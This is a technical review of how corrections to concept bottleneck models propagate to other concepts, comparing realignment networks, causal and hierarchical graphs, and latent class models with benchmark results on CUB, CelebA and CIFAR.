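
1. The CBM predicts the concepts.
2. The realignment network revises the list, and the program computes the cross-entropy between the revised list and the annotations.
3. The uncertainty policy uses the revised probabilities to pick the next concept.
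4. The program writes the annotated value of that concept into the CBM's original list.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has corrected every concept.

The loss adds up the cross-entropies from all the steps. If c̃ₜ is the list after t corrections, u(c̃ₜ) the revised list and c the annotations, it is

L = (1/T) × Σₜ CE(u(c̃ₜ), c), for t = 0, 1, …, T

Corrected concepts add nothing to the loss, because the revised list already contains their true values. The early steps therefore contribute most to the loss, which suits a user who will make only a few corrections.

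The sum starts at t = 0, before any correction, so the network also learns to improve the CBM's first predictions. For example, it might lower overconfident probabilities. Part of its gain may therefore be unrelated to corrections.

In the post-hoc version, the CBM stays frozen while the realignment network trains. A concept predictor usually makes fewer mistakes on its own training images than on new ones, so a realignment network trained on the same images may learn to give the uncorrected predictions too much weight.

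The network can also train together with the rest of the model. Singhi and colleagues do this with an intervention-aware CEM, whose training already simulates corrections and penalizes label errors more heavily after a correction than before it. Joint training lets the label predictor adapt to the revised concepts, whereas a frozen label predictor has to work with values it never received in training.

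### What the network can't tell apart

The realignment network's only information about the photograph is the concept list. Suppose a branch hides the belly in one photograph, while another clearly shows a dull yellowish grey belly. The CBM may give a yellow belly a probability of 0.5 in both. If the rest of the list also matches, the network makes the same update for both birds, although confirming a yellow breast should probably raise that probability more when the belly is hidden. A covariance matrix computed from the image could treat the two cases differently.

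The list does contain some information about how clear the photograph is. A probability of 0.99 for a yellow belly usually means the CBM had good evidence, and the annotations show how often such predictions are right. The network therefore learns how concepts depend on each other given the CBM's predictions, which is much closer to what propagation requires than the plain correlation between breasts and bellies.

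Filling in a correction also erases the prediction it replaces. Suppose the CBM gave a yellow breast a probability of 0.95 in one photograph and 0.05 in another, its other predictions were the same for both, and a person reports a yellow breast in both. The network receives the same list for each photograph, even though the CBM was confidently wrong about the second, which is a reason to doubt its belly prediction there too. The contradiction is often still detectable from the other concepts, because a yellow breast is out of place in a list that otherwise describes a grey bird.

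The network's input also doesn't mark which values came from the person. A predicted 0.999 is almost the same input as a confirmed 1, so a confident error by the CBM can affect the other concepts nearly as much as a person's answer.

### Updates without a joint distribution

The four probabilities in the first bird table determine every possible update. The realignment network doesn't compute its updates from such a table, so they aren't guaranteed to be consistent with each other.

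Suppose "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" both start at a probability of 0.5. The network might raise belly to 0.8 when a person confirms breast, but raise breast only to 0.6 when a person confirms belly. The first update implies that both are yellow with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the second implies 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The probability of the same two answers then depends on which question comes first. The network can also fail the test of averages. If "yes" to breast moves belly to 0.8 and "no" moves it to 0.3, asking about breast raises the expected probability of belly from 0.5 to 0.55 before the person answers.

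The default network does pass the other test for exact conditioning. Once a person has corrected the breast and the crown, the network receives the same input list whichever was corrected first, so it gives the same revised value for the belly.

These inconsistencies may be small in practice. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the true probability of a concept given the input list, so plenty of training data should make the updates more consistent, though not fully, because each correction erases a prediction. An explicit distribution doesn't guarantee good updates either. The stochastic CBM's confidence-region rule also fails the test of averages, and the model's standard training doesn't evaluate the result of a correction. Realignment is trained on that result, so updates that regularly overshoot raise the loss.

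However, realignment gives a user less to inspect. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly represent the correlations between concepts. To find out what a correction to the breast would change, a user has to try it on particular photographs.

### How much realignment helps

Singhi and colleagues added post-hoc realignment to a CEM and three kinds of CBM. The sequential CBM trains its label predictor on predicted concepts, the independent CBM trains it on true concepts, and the joint CBM trains the concept and label predictors together. The first three result columns give the area under the curve of concept loss against the number of corrections, so lower is better. The last column gives the average label accuracy over the CUB curve.

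| Without → with realignment | CUB: concept loss | AwA2: concept loss | CelebA: concept loss | CUB: average label accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential CBM | 6.71 → 3.15 | 4.26 → 1.13 | 1.59 → 1.52 | 87.9 → 89.7 |
| Independent CBM | 6.71 → 3.15 | 4.26 → 1.13 | 1.59 → 1.52 | 94.8 → 95.7 |
| Joint CBM | 5.93 → 3.67 | 4.77 → 1.48 | 3.06 → 1.76 | 92.2 → 93.2 |
| CEM | 5.99 → 3.20 | 4.90 → 1.69 | 1.61 → 1.46 | 90.1 → 91.4 |

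For the sequential CBM, realignment cuts the concept loss area by 53% on CUB and 73% on AwA2, but by only 4% on CelebA, which has just eight noisy concepts. With realignment, reducing the concept loss to a tenth of its initial value takes 11 corrections instead of 23 on CUB, and about 16 instead of more than 60 on AwA2.

The paper's claim that realignment can save over 70% of corrections comes from the AwA2 figure. The savings are smaller for label accuracy. With realignment, the sequential CBM reaches 98% on AwA2 after 12 corrections instead of 19. On CUB it reaches 93.9%, the most its label predictor can achieve, after about 16 corrections instead of 24.

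Some of the improvement in concept loss may come from better calibration. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. A wrong prediction made with probability 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, while one made with probability 0.9 has a loss of 2.3. A network that only made overconfident predictions more cautious could lower the loss a lot without propagating the correction to other concepts.

The joint CBM's results on CelebA look like a case of this. Realignment lowers its concept loss area from 3.06 to 1.76, which is still worse than the sequential CBM without realignment. The joint CBM's average label accuracy hardly changes, from 34.1% to 34.2%. Most of the improvement in concept loss probably came from repairing predictions that joint training had distorted. Training a second realignment network without any simulated corrections would show how much of the improvement comes from this repair.

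The way the label predictor is trained affects label accuracy on CUB more than realignment does. Training it on true concepts instead of predicted ones raises the average accuracy by 6.9 points without realignment, while realignment adds 1.8 points to the sequential CBM and 0.9 to the independent one. Someone who wants corrections to work better should probably start with the label predictor.

Realignment also helps the intervention-aware CEM, both post hoc and with joint training. With realignment, lowering this model's concept loss on CUB from 0.5 to 0.1 takes 11 corrections instead of 20. Label accuracy also improves, but by less.

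Two photographs that Singhi and colleagues selected show the effect on individual birds. After one correction, the model still labels a Crested Auklet as a Parakeet Auklet, with or without realignment. It predicts the right species after four corrections with realignment and after ten without. For a Groove-billed Ani that the model mislabels as a Common Raven, it takes four corrections with realignment and six without.

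### Memory and feedback

The default network starts afresh after each correction. Singhi and colleagues also tried an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next and so could in principle retain the predictions that corrections erase. It brought little benefit on CUB, so those predictions probably matter little there.

They also tried feeding the network its own previous output instead of the CBM's original predictions, so that each revision would build on the last. This worked slightly worse, probably because the network counts the same evidence twice. Suppose confirming a yellow breast multiplies the odds of a yellow belly by four, raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.8. If the 0.8 goes back in as though it came from the photograph, and the confirmed breast is still in the list, the network may multiply the odds by four again and return 0.94. Training can make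 the network discount its earlier output, but starting from the original predictions avoids the problem.

### How much of the gain comes from better questions?

Realignment changes both the next question and the values that the label predictor receives. Singhi and colleagues separated these effects on CUB by comparing three set-ups:

- a CBM without realignment
- a CBM with realignment, where the policy still chooses questions from the CBM's original predictions
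- a CBM with realignment, where the policy chooses questions from the revised predictions

In the first two, the questions come in the same order, so any difference between them comes from the revised values alone. The revised values helped, but the gain was much larger when the policy also used the revised predictions.

Much of the saving therefore depends on letting the model choose the questions. A birdwatcher who scans the list and corrects whatever seems wrong will get the revised values but won't benefit from better questions. The same may be true in a clinic where doctors record findings in a fixed order.

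### Training under one policy and using another

The correction policy used during training also affects how well the network works. Singhi and colleagues trained one realignment network with the uncertainty policy and another with corrections in random order, then tested both with random corrections on CUB. The network trained with the uncertainty policy still helped, but the one trained with random corrections was clearly better.

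One would expect this from a network that learns from corrected lists. Under the uncertainty policy, the model was usually unsure about a breast concept that the human confirmed, and it was already confident about the concepts that remain late in the sequence. Under random corrections, most answers confirm something the model already predicted, and very uncertain concepts can remain uncorrected until the end. The right update for the same list can therefore differ between the two policies. An explicit distribution doesn't have this problem if the conditioning is exact, because its training doesn't involve a policy.

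Using the same correction policy in training and testing may not be enough, though. Hoffmann and colleagues trained one version of their covariance module on random corrections. When the test questions were also random, its average concept accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 97.1% for the simple version and 96.6% for an ordinary CBM. One possible cause is that training always corrected exactly a fifth of the concepts, so the module never saw cases with just one or two answers.

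The order of questions can also matter when a fixed rule spreads the correction. *TRACE* (2026) presents a CBM that uses a series of 3D brain scans to assess how a glioblastoma, an aggressive tumour, is responding to treatment. Some of its concepts are measurements, and others are calculated from them, such as the percentage change in size and whether it passes a threshold. When true values were supplied in random order, the model did worse after more than two corrections than with none. For instance, if a doctor corrects the latest measurement but not an earlier one that is also wrong, the calculated change combines a true value with a false one. Ordering the corrections by usefulness worked much better and raised the score by up to 26 points on one part of the data.

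Realignment's training includes many such half-corrected lists, so it could learn to handle them, but only the kinds that its training policy produces.

### Comparisons still to be made

Several later papers on propagation don't test realignment. Park didn't compare it with the latent class model, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* doesn't use it as a baseline. The post-hoc covariance module is the closest alternative, but Hoffmann and colleagues compared it only with an ordinary CBM and a stochastic one. It is therefore unclear whether training directly on corrections makes up for the lack of an explicit distribution.

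*When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to evaluate corrections that would suit realignment, although the paper doesn't apply it to this method. It measures the benefit and harm of corrections separately, and distinguishes the quality of the first prediction from the response to a correction. The paper compares two training methods on breast ultrasound images, starting from the same predictions. In all 21 comparisons, the method whose corrections did less harm also lost more of the benefit. For realignment, the same analysis would show how much of the improvement precedes the first correction, and how often an update worsens the prediction for a photograph while the average improves.

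## Should a correction follow a causal graph or a hierarchy of concepts?

A covariance matrix or a realignment network can link any two concepts that tend to occur together. A graph is more restrictive because a correction can travel only along its links. In a causal graph, links run from causes to effects, while in a hierarchy they connect general concepts such as "animal" to specific ones such as "dog".

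The main causal designs pass a correction only from causes to effects. Whether they should depends on what kind of information a correction is.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Suppose 30 out of 100 people smoke, and half of the smokers and a tenth of the non-smokers cough. Then 15 smokers and 7 non-smokers cough. Learning that someone coughs raises the probability that they smoke from 0.30 to 15/22, or about 0.68. Making someone cough with pepper leaves that probability at 0.30, because coughing doesn't cause smoking.

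Observing a cause and setting it give the same probability for its effect, as long as no other factor influences both the cause and the effect. In that case, the probability of a cough is 0.5 for someone who turns out to be a smoker and also for someone who takes up smoking.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for setting a variable X to the value x. To compute the result, one deletes every arrow into X in the causal graph, fixes X at x and recalculates its effects. The causes of X keep their old probabilities. If one instead observes that X = x, the arrows stay in place, and Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of X's causes as well as its effects.

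### Which of the two is a correction?

A birdwatcher who tells a model that a bird's breast is yellow is reporting the bird's existing color, not changing it. The correction is therefore evidence about the input, and the right response is exact conditioning, which also updates the corrected concept's causes.

The Asia network, a standard teaching example about lung disease, shows what goes wrong when a correction updates only the effects of the corrected concept. The network includes a variable called "tuberculosis or lung cancer", which is present when the patient has at least one of the two diseases. Suppose a model gives each disease a probability of 0.05, independently of the other, and a doctor reports that the combined variable is present. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each disease rises to 0.05/0.0975, or about 0.51. A model that updates only effects leaves both at 0.05, which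 implies that the patient probably has neither disease, even though the doctor reported at least one.

Breast and belly colour are a harder case for causal designs. Neither causes the other, and their common cause, the species, may not be among the concepts. If a human corrects breast colour, a model that updates only the effects of the corrected concept would leave belly colour unchanged, although this kind of correction is what motivated propagation.

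*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless describes a correction as a special case of setting, in which the new value is the true one. There are two good reasons to want a model that can handle setting.

One reason to follow a causal graph is that people ask what-if questions. A doctor who wants to know what would happen if a patient stopped smoking needs the effects of that change, not the clues it would give about the patient's past. De Felice and colleagues tested such a question with an invented hiring manager who favours attractive applicants. The manager's idea of "qualified" depends on looks, and the decision to hire depends partly on "qualified". Holding "qualified" fixed should therefore remove the influence of attractiveness on the decision. In their causal model, the remaining effect of attractiveness was 0.0%,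 compared with 14.8% in a stochastic CBM and 21.9% in a CBM with a linear label predictor.

The other argument for leaving the cause unchanged is that the probability of a cause given its effect is less stable than the probability of the effect given its cause. If the share of smokers falls from 30% to 10%, half of the smokers still cough, but the probability that a coughing person smokes falls from 0.68 to 0.36. A model that learned the old figure will now overestimate this probability. But ignoring the cough leaves the probability at 0.10, which is also far from 0.36. It is better to keep the probabilities that smokers and non-smokers cough, which are stable, and apply Bayes' rule with the new share of smokers. Knowing the causal direction helps identify which probabilities to keep, but it doesn't justify leaving the cause unchanged.

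### Where the causal graph comes from

In a causally reliable CBM, experts can supply the graph. De Felice and colleagues also built a pipeline that produces one automatically. It uses greedy equivalence search, which starts with no links and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit to the concept annotations. When no addition helps, the search removes links in the same way.

Annotations alone often don't determine which way an arrow points. The smoking figures, for instance, fit an arrow from coughing to smoking just as well. The pipeline passes each undirected link to the language model GPT-4o, along with relevant passages from web pages and scientific papers. GPT-4o outputs a direction or rejects the link. The pipeline repeats each question ten times and keeps the most frequent answer.

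De Felice and colleagues checked the result on five networks whose true links are known:

| Network | True links | Wrong links after the search | Wrong links after GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance risks) | 52 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (hail forecasts) | 66 | 22 | 22 |

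The language model helped most on Sachs, where it relied on the retrieved passages. Without them, 12 links were wrong instead of 7. The language model made no difference on the largest network.

### How a correction moves from causes to effects

The model first computes a vector for each concept from the input. Concepts without causes in the graph, such as smoking, get their probabilities directly from their vectors. Every other concept gets its probability from its causes. In the Asia network, for example,

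p(shortness of breath) = σ(θ₁ × p(bronchitis) + θ₂ × p(tuberculosis or lung cancer))

where σ is the sigmoid function. A small network computes the weights θ₁ and θ₂ from the vector for shortness of breath, so they differ from patient to patient.

A correction replaces one concept's probability with 0 or 1. The model then recalculates the concept's direct effects, then their effects, and so on down to the label. The weights stay the same because they depend only on the input.

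These flexible weights can make a correction shift a related concept in the wrong direction, even when the arrow between them is correct. For one patient in the paper, the weight on "tuberculosis or lung cancer" is negative, although these diseases cause shortness of breath. Suppose bronchitis has weight 1 and probability 0.2, and "tuberculosis or lung cancer" has weight −2 and probability 0.9. Shortness of breath then has probability σ(−1.6), or 0.17. If a doctor rules out both tuberculosis and lung cancer, that probability rises to σ(0.2), or 0.55, when it should fall.

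De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can fit any relationship between input and concepts, whatever the graph. This protects its initial predictions from mistakes in the graph. On the Insurance dataset, label accuracy was 66.4% with both the true graph and the learned one. Good accuracy before corrections is therefore no evidence that the graph's arrows, which corrections depend on, are right.

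### What happened after corrections

Before any corrections, the causal model was about as accurate as the other models. On CelebA it reached 74.7%, the same as a CEM, while a CBM with a linear label predictor reached 71.1%.

De Felice and colleagues then corrected concepts level by level, starting at the top of the graph, and measured accuracy on everything further down. The causal model improved more than the others with fewer corrections. They report that intermediate concepts improved only in the causal model, which is surprising because one of the other models was a stochastic CBM.

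The test suits a model that passes corrections downwards, because it starts with causes and scores only concepts below the corrected ones. A model therefore gets no credit for inferring a disease from a symptom.

In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) got weaker results when they corrected randomly chosen concepts. On a version of CelebA with seven concepts, the causal model's label accuracy hardly changed until they had corrected more than five. They couldn't use the causal model on CUB because it doesn't allow the two-way links they had drawn between related colours and patterns.

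Classification raises a more basic problem, because the label often causes the concepts. Diseases cause symptoms, and a bird's species determines its colours. The causal model discards every concept that isn't a direct or indirect cause of the label. When the label is shortness of breath, the model discards X-ray anomalies, although an abnormal X-ray is good evidence of the lung disease behind the symptom. With a biologically correct graph for CUB, correcting a feather colour could never change the predicted species. De Felice and colleagues avoided this by replacing the species with an invented label, "survival", which they calculated from concepts such as camouflage.

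### Removing a spurious link

The graph was more clearly useful against a spurious correlation. De Felice and colleagues labelled images of handwritten digits as odd or even, and coloured them so that all the odd digits in the training set were green and the even ones were red or blue. In the test set, the even digits were green.

At first every model, including the causal one, failed on the test images because the image networks had learned to rely on colour. The search algorithm had also linked colour to the label, but GPT-4o rejected that link. When a program supplied the true digit, the causal model's accuracy rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. The other models' label predictors still received the colour, which indicated the wrong label in the test images.

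This is encouraging, but the spurious link connected a concept to the label rather than to another concept. It was also easy to reject, because ink colour obviously doesn't make a number odd. The error count on Hailfinder did not change, which suggests that a language model is less reliable where the right answer requires specialist knowledge.

### A graph of the model's own reasoning

Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Concept Graph Models*, learn the graph together with the rest of the model. During training, each concept has two copies. The model predicts the first copy from the image and the second from the first copies of the other concepts. Training sets the first copies to their true values, so the model is trained to predict concepts from correct values, as it must after a correction. Training also drops weak links and penalises loops. Afterwards, the two copies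 merge into one graph, and corrections pass along its arrows.

These arrows show which concepts the model uses to predict others, not what causes what in the world. Dominici and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts smoking from lung cancer and heart attacks from smoking, although in reality smoking causes lung cancer. In this model, correcting lung cancer also updates smoking, as it should, but correcting smoking leaves lung cancer unchanged. The autoregressive CBM also predicts in one direction only, but it updates earlier concepts by reweighting its samples. Since the arrows here don't represent real causes, there is no causal reason to leave out a step that updates earlier concepts.

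One of their examples shows how seeing and setting can call for different predictions. They set "wearing lipstick" to present for a face in CelebA, and the model also changed "heavy makeup" to present. This is a sensible response to a correction, because people who wear lipstick in photographs often wear other make-up too, but it is the wrong prediction of what would happen if the person put on lipstick.

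Dominici and colleagues report that seven corrections on CelebA raised accuracy on the uncorrected concepts and the label by about 15 percentage points, although the scale of their chart is labelled only up to 10. A CBM and a CEM gained a similar amount only when all the concepts were corrected. Kalampalikis and colleagues also found that this design responded well to corrections on CelebA, but the version that discovered its own graph did poorly until they had corrected most concepts. Training was too slow for a graph as large as CUB's.

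A correction can also follow a learned graph that is not described as causal. The model in *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) passes a corrected value to neighbouring concepts in a single run of the network, without the search that an energy-based model needs. Corrections worked better with the graph than without it, whether or not the training data included concept annotations.

### From general concepts to specific ones

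The links in a hierarchy of concepts hold because of what the words mean. A dog is an animal, so "dog" without "animal" is a contradiction whether someone observed the values or set them. The dispute about observing versus setting values therefore matters much less for a hierarchy than for a causal graph.

Suppose a model gives "animal" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.2 for a blurred photograph. Exact conditioning then gives:

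| The person's answer | Update to the other concept |
|---|---|
| Not an animal | Dog falls from 0.2 to 0 |
| An animal | Dog rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 |
| A dog | Animal rises from 0.5 to 1 |
| Not a dog | Animal falls from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 |

If the general concept is absent, so are all the specific ones. If it is present, each specific one becomes more likely but not certain.

*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) uses the first row of this table. The model takes its hierarchy from HyCoCLIP, a trained network that places images and phrases in hyperbolic space. Room in this space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. General phrases lie near the centre and specific ones further out.

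Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre. With the paper's settings, the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is arcsin(0.253/r), where r is the length of the concept's vector. A general concept with r = 0.27 has an angle of 70°, and a more specific one with r = 0.5 has an angle of 30°. If "dog" lies inside the cone of "animal", the model treats "dog" as entailing "animal". An image activates a concept if it lies inside or close to the concept's cone.

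When a person switches off a general concept, the model also switches off every concept inside a widened version of the general concept's cone. Uyterlinde and colleagues fitted the widening factor, 8.62 × (r − 0.09), to about 4,500 pairs of general and specific terms from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

This rule is loose enough to include concepts that are merely similar. Multiplying the factor by the cone's angle gives a limit of 103° to 108° for any r between 0.27 and 0.5, so the factor almost cancels the narrowing of the cones. At 0°, the specific concept lies straight out beyond the general one, while above 90° it lies off to the side or back towards the centre.

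### The locker room and the server room

In the paper's example, the model mistakes a locker room for a server room. A person switches off "electrical equipment", and the model also switches off "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment". The label then changes to "locker room", but it stays wrong if only "electrical equipment" is switched off.

"Circuit breaker" correctly entails "electrical equipment", but "technical equipment" is, if anything, the broader term, so a room without electrical equipment could still contain other technical equipment. The mistaken link did no harm here and may even have helped to correct the label.

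Uyterlinde and colleagues also simulated a person who switches off concepts that contribute to a wrong label but are absent from the image. Their model changed to the right label for 19% more images than a label-free CBM did. The two models use different image networks and activate concepts differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of propagation. Running the hyperbolic model on the same images with and without propagation would measure that effect.

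Adding propagation to the label-free CBM through WordNet's hierarchy made no measurable difference. Only 101 of the 613 concepts for CIFAR-100 appear in WordNet, and none of the concepts that contributed most to the predictions had more specific terms below them in the hierarchy. Learned geometry covers far more phrases than a dictionary, but it also produces unwanted links like the one to "technical equipment".

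The hyperbolic model's predictions also violate its own hierarchy fairly often. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, only 54% of the active specific concepts had an active general concept at the threshold used in the main experiments, compared with 43% for the label-free CBM. Someone who wants to remove a whole group of wrong concepts by turning off their general concept may therefore find that it is already off.

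### Passing information upwards

Switching off specific concepts uses only one of the two certain inferences in the table. The other goes from a specific concept to a general one, such as from "dog" to "animal". Kalampalikis and colleagues let a designer draw a one-way arrow from "clothes" to "tops". After a correction to "clothes", their model computes the internal value that would have produced the corrected probability and passes it to "tops". Correcting "tops" does not change "clothes", although a top is certainly clothing.

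In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) pass information from specific concepts up to general ones. Their model bases its estimate of "contains vegetables" partly on the most probable specific concept below it, such as onions or carrots. They assume that a general concept is present only if one of its listed specific concepts is. This makes corrections more informative. If onions and carrots are the only vegetables listed, a dish with vegetables but no carrots must contain onions. But if the list is missing a vegetable, such as peas, the same reasoning leads to the wrong conclusion that a dish of peas contains onions.

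### What a wrong or missing link costs

A correction that follows a causal graph can change only the concepts that a path connects to the corrected one. If a link is missing, the correction may not reach a concept it should change. The graph that De Felice and colleagues learned for the Asia dataset lacks the link from "been in Asia" to "tuberculosis", so correcting a patient's travel history can't change the estimate for tuberculosis. An invented link makes the correction change a concept it shouldn't, and a reversed link can cause both errors.

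De Felice and colleagues score a learned graph by giving a penalty of 1 to each invented link, 1/3 to each reversed link and 1/4 to each missing link. They consider inventing links riskier than omitting them because an invented link can introduce spurious correlations, while a missing one mainly reduces accuracy. This ranking makes sense for corrections too. If a link is missing, the correction doesn't reach the other concept, as in a standard CBM, but the person can still correct that concept directly. An invented link may turn a correct prediction into a wrong one that nobody will check again.

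A model could keep the causal graph and still treat corrections as evidence, using Bayes' rule to update causes as well as effects. Errors could then spread further, from a symptom up to a disease and down to its other symptoms, but only along existing links. The Asia network would be good for comparing the two approaches because its true graph and probabilities are known. The test would have to correct symptoms and score the model's predictions of the diseases that cause them.

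## How many corrections does propagation save?

The number of corrections saved depends heavily on the dataset. On CUB, the best design needs about 3 corrections for a bird it first misidentifies, while a hard CBM needs about 14. The savings are much smaller on images whose concepts vary within a class, and much of the apparent gain there comes from better predictions before any correction.

No experiment compares all the designs. The widest comparison, from November 2026, is by a single author, Park, who made it to support a new model, the latent class CBM.

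### Latent classes, covariance matrices and energies side by side

Park used the same image network for every model on a given dataset, trained each model five or ten times, and used the uncertainty policy to choose the questions. The latent class model had more settings to tune. Park searched 270 combinations for it, while the settings it shares with the hard CBM have only 30 combinations. The extra tuning probably helped the latent class model a little, but on the image datasets the gaps between models are much larger than the variation between training runs.

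The clearest result is on CUB, where five corrections raise the latent class model's label accuracy from 72.4% to 96.9%, the stochastic CBM's from 69.9% to 87.5%, and the hard CBM's from 67.3% to 76.8%. The latent class model's lead over the hard CBM grows from five points to 20 after five corrections, so better initial predictions can't explain most of the final lead.

The next table gives each model's AUC. For CIFAR-100, it covers only the first 100 of 892 possible corrections.

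| AUC (%) | Synthetic | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 70.8 | 96.0 | 81.9 | 45.2 |
| Stochastic CBM, global matrix | 74.9 | 97.6 | 82.5 | 47.6 |
| Stochastic CBM, per-image matrix | 74.8 | 98.0 | 83.0 | 48.5 |
| Latent class CBM | 76.9 | 99.3 | 84.5 | 51.0 |
| Energy-based CBM | – | 86.3 | 75.3 | 33.3 |

Part of the latent class model's lead has nothing to do with latent classes. Its training includes the extra loss on true concept lists, which the other models in the table lack. Park checked what happens on CIFAR-10 when all the models have this loss or none do:

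| CIFAR-10 AUC (%) | Without the extra loss | With the extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 81.9 | 82.9 |
| Stochastic CBM, per-image matrix | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Latent class CBM | 82.7 | 84.5 |

Without the loss, the stochastic CBM slightly outperforms the latent class model. In a like-for-like comparison, modelling the dependence between concepts improves performance by 0.8 to 1.6 points on this dataset, rather than the 2.5 points in the main table.

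The latent class model's lead also depends on how many concept annotations are available for training. On CIFAR-100, its AUC is 5.9 points above the hard CBM's when every annotation is present. The lead fell to 4.9 points when Park deleted 30% of the annotations at random, to 3.0 with half deleted, and to 1.1 with 70% deleted. With 70% deleted, both versions of the stochastic CBM did better than the latent class model. A model needs many examples of concepts occurring together to make good use of a correction, and annotations are the expensive part of building a CBM.

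### Two designs that did less well

On all three image datasets, the energy-based CBM has a lower AUC than the hard CBM, which does not propagate corrections. On CIFAR-100, corrections lowered the energy-based CBM's accuracy from 37.6% before any correction to an average of 33.3% over the curve.

Part of the reason may be that its probabilities are less well calibrated. The average calibration error per concept on CIFAR-10 is 10.9%, about twice the hard CBM's, and the uncertainty policy uses these probabilities to choose questions. Switching from the image to the concepts to predict the label lowered accuracy in the robot experiments and may also contribute here.

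Those experiments support Park's result, and the group that ran them had no rival model to promote. In one version, Skirzyński and colleagues gave the models a concept list that covered only six of the ten foot shapes. Up to one true correction per robot raised a standard CBM's accuracy from 77.6% to 83.5%, but lowered the energy-based model's from 74.0% to 72.5%. After up to three corrections, the energy-based model was at 74.5%, about where it had started.

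Park's intervention curves leave out the autoregressive CBM, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues compared it with their stochastic CBM on the synthetic data, CUB and CIFAR-10. The autoregressive CBM responded to corrections better than a hard CBM, but its concept accuracy rose more slowly than the stochastic CBM's. Its label accuracy matched or exceeded the stochastic CBM's only when nearly all the concepts had been set to their true values. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this late improvement to its label predictor, which is trained on true concepts. On CIFAR-100, its label accuracy dipped during the corrections, probably because a predictor trained on true concepts performs poorly on the model's own noisy concept predictions.

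### From an average to a number of corrections

On CUB, the latent class model leads the hard CBM by 20 points after five corrections but by only 3.3 points in AUC. The AUC averages over all 112 corrections, so the long flat part of the curve dilutes the early lead. A model that led by 20 points for ten corrections and then matched the other would lead by less than two points in AUC.

On CUB, we can estimate the average number of corrections a bird needs from the AUC. At each step, the share of birds with a wrong label is 100% minus the accuracy. Adding up these shares over all 112 steps gives the average number of steps a bird spends with a wrong label, which equals the number of corrections it needs if its label stays right once it is right. For the hard CBM, the average error over the curve is 4.0%, so a bird needs about 0.040 × 112 = 4.5 corrections.

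Most birds need none, because the model identifies them correctly from the start. Dividing by the share of birds that are wrong at the start gives the number for the others:

| CUB, uncertainty policy | Corrections per bird | Corrections per bird misidentified at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 4.5 | 14 |
| Stochastic CBM, per-image matrix | 2.3 | 8 |
| Latent class CBM | 0.8 | 3 |

These figures are rough because a bird whose label stays wrong after every correction counts as needing 112 corrections, which inflates the numbers for models with a lower accuracy ceiling. Still, saving around ten corrections per misidentified bird is enough to determine whether anyone would bother to correct the model.

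The same conversion doesn't work on CIFAR-10, where many labels stay wrong even when every concept has its annotated value. The models can still be compared by how many steps they have the right label. Over a full sequence of 143 corrections, the latent class model has the right label for 3.6 more steps than the hard CBM, and the stochastic CBM has it for 1.5 more steps than the hard CBM. With the extra loss in all three models, the latent class model's advantage shrinks to about 2.3 steps.

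### What remains when the questions come in random order

Choosing questions well saves many corrections even without propagation. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) tested this with standard CBMs on CUB in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Halving the label error took 43 corrections in random order but only 12 with the uncertainty policy. When each answer filled in a group of related concepts, halving the error took 11 groups in random order and 7 with the policy.

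Since propagation also changes which questions the policy asks, random order is the better test of the updates themselves. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose group also developed the stochastic CBM, ran both orders on CUB. Converting their AUCs in the same way gives:

| Corrections per bird on CUB | Uncertainty policy | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Stochastic CBM, global matrix | 3.7 | 10.2 |
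| Stochastic CBM, per-image matrix | 4.0 | 8.6 |

On CUB, asking about concepts the model is uncertain about, rather than random ones, saves the ordinary CBM seven corrections per bird. Adding a covariance matrix saves about one more if concepts are chosen by uncertainty, and two to three if they are chosen at random. The covariance updates are therefore useful on their own, but choosing concepts by uncertainty is the better option for someone who can implement only one improvement.

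Park, too, found that the latent class model had the highest AUC in random order on the synthetic data, CUB and CIFAR-10. But a stronger image network leaves the updates with little to add. When Park used a frozen CLIP network and corrected concepts at random, the results were:

| Label accuracy (%) | Before corrections | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: hard CBM | 86.8 | 87.4 | 89.3 |
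| CIFAR-10: latent class CBM | 87.7 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| CIFAR-100: hard CBM | 62.0 | 62.6 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-100: latent class CBM | 65.5 | 65.9 | 67.5 |

The latent class model is ahead throughout, but corrections don't widen its lead. On CIFAR-10, fifty corrections raise its accuracy by 2.2 points and the hard CBM's by 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, they raise both by 2.0 points.

This is a hard test for propagation because CLIP also supplied the concept labels, so its features should nearly determine them and leave little to propagate. Still, the result fits the expectation that gains shrink on stronger networks. The main CIFAR experiments used a small network with two convolutional layers.

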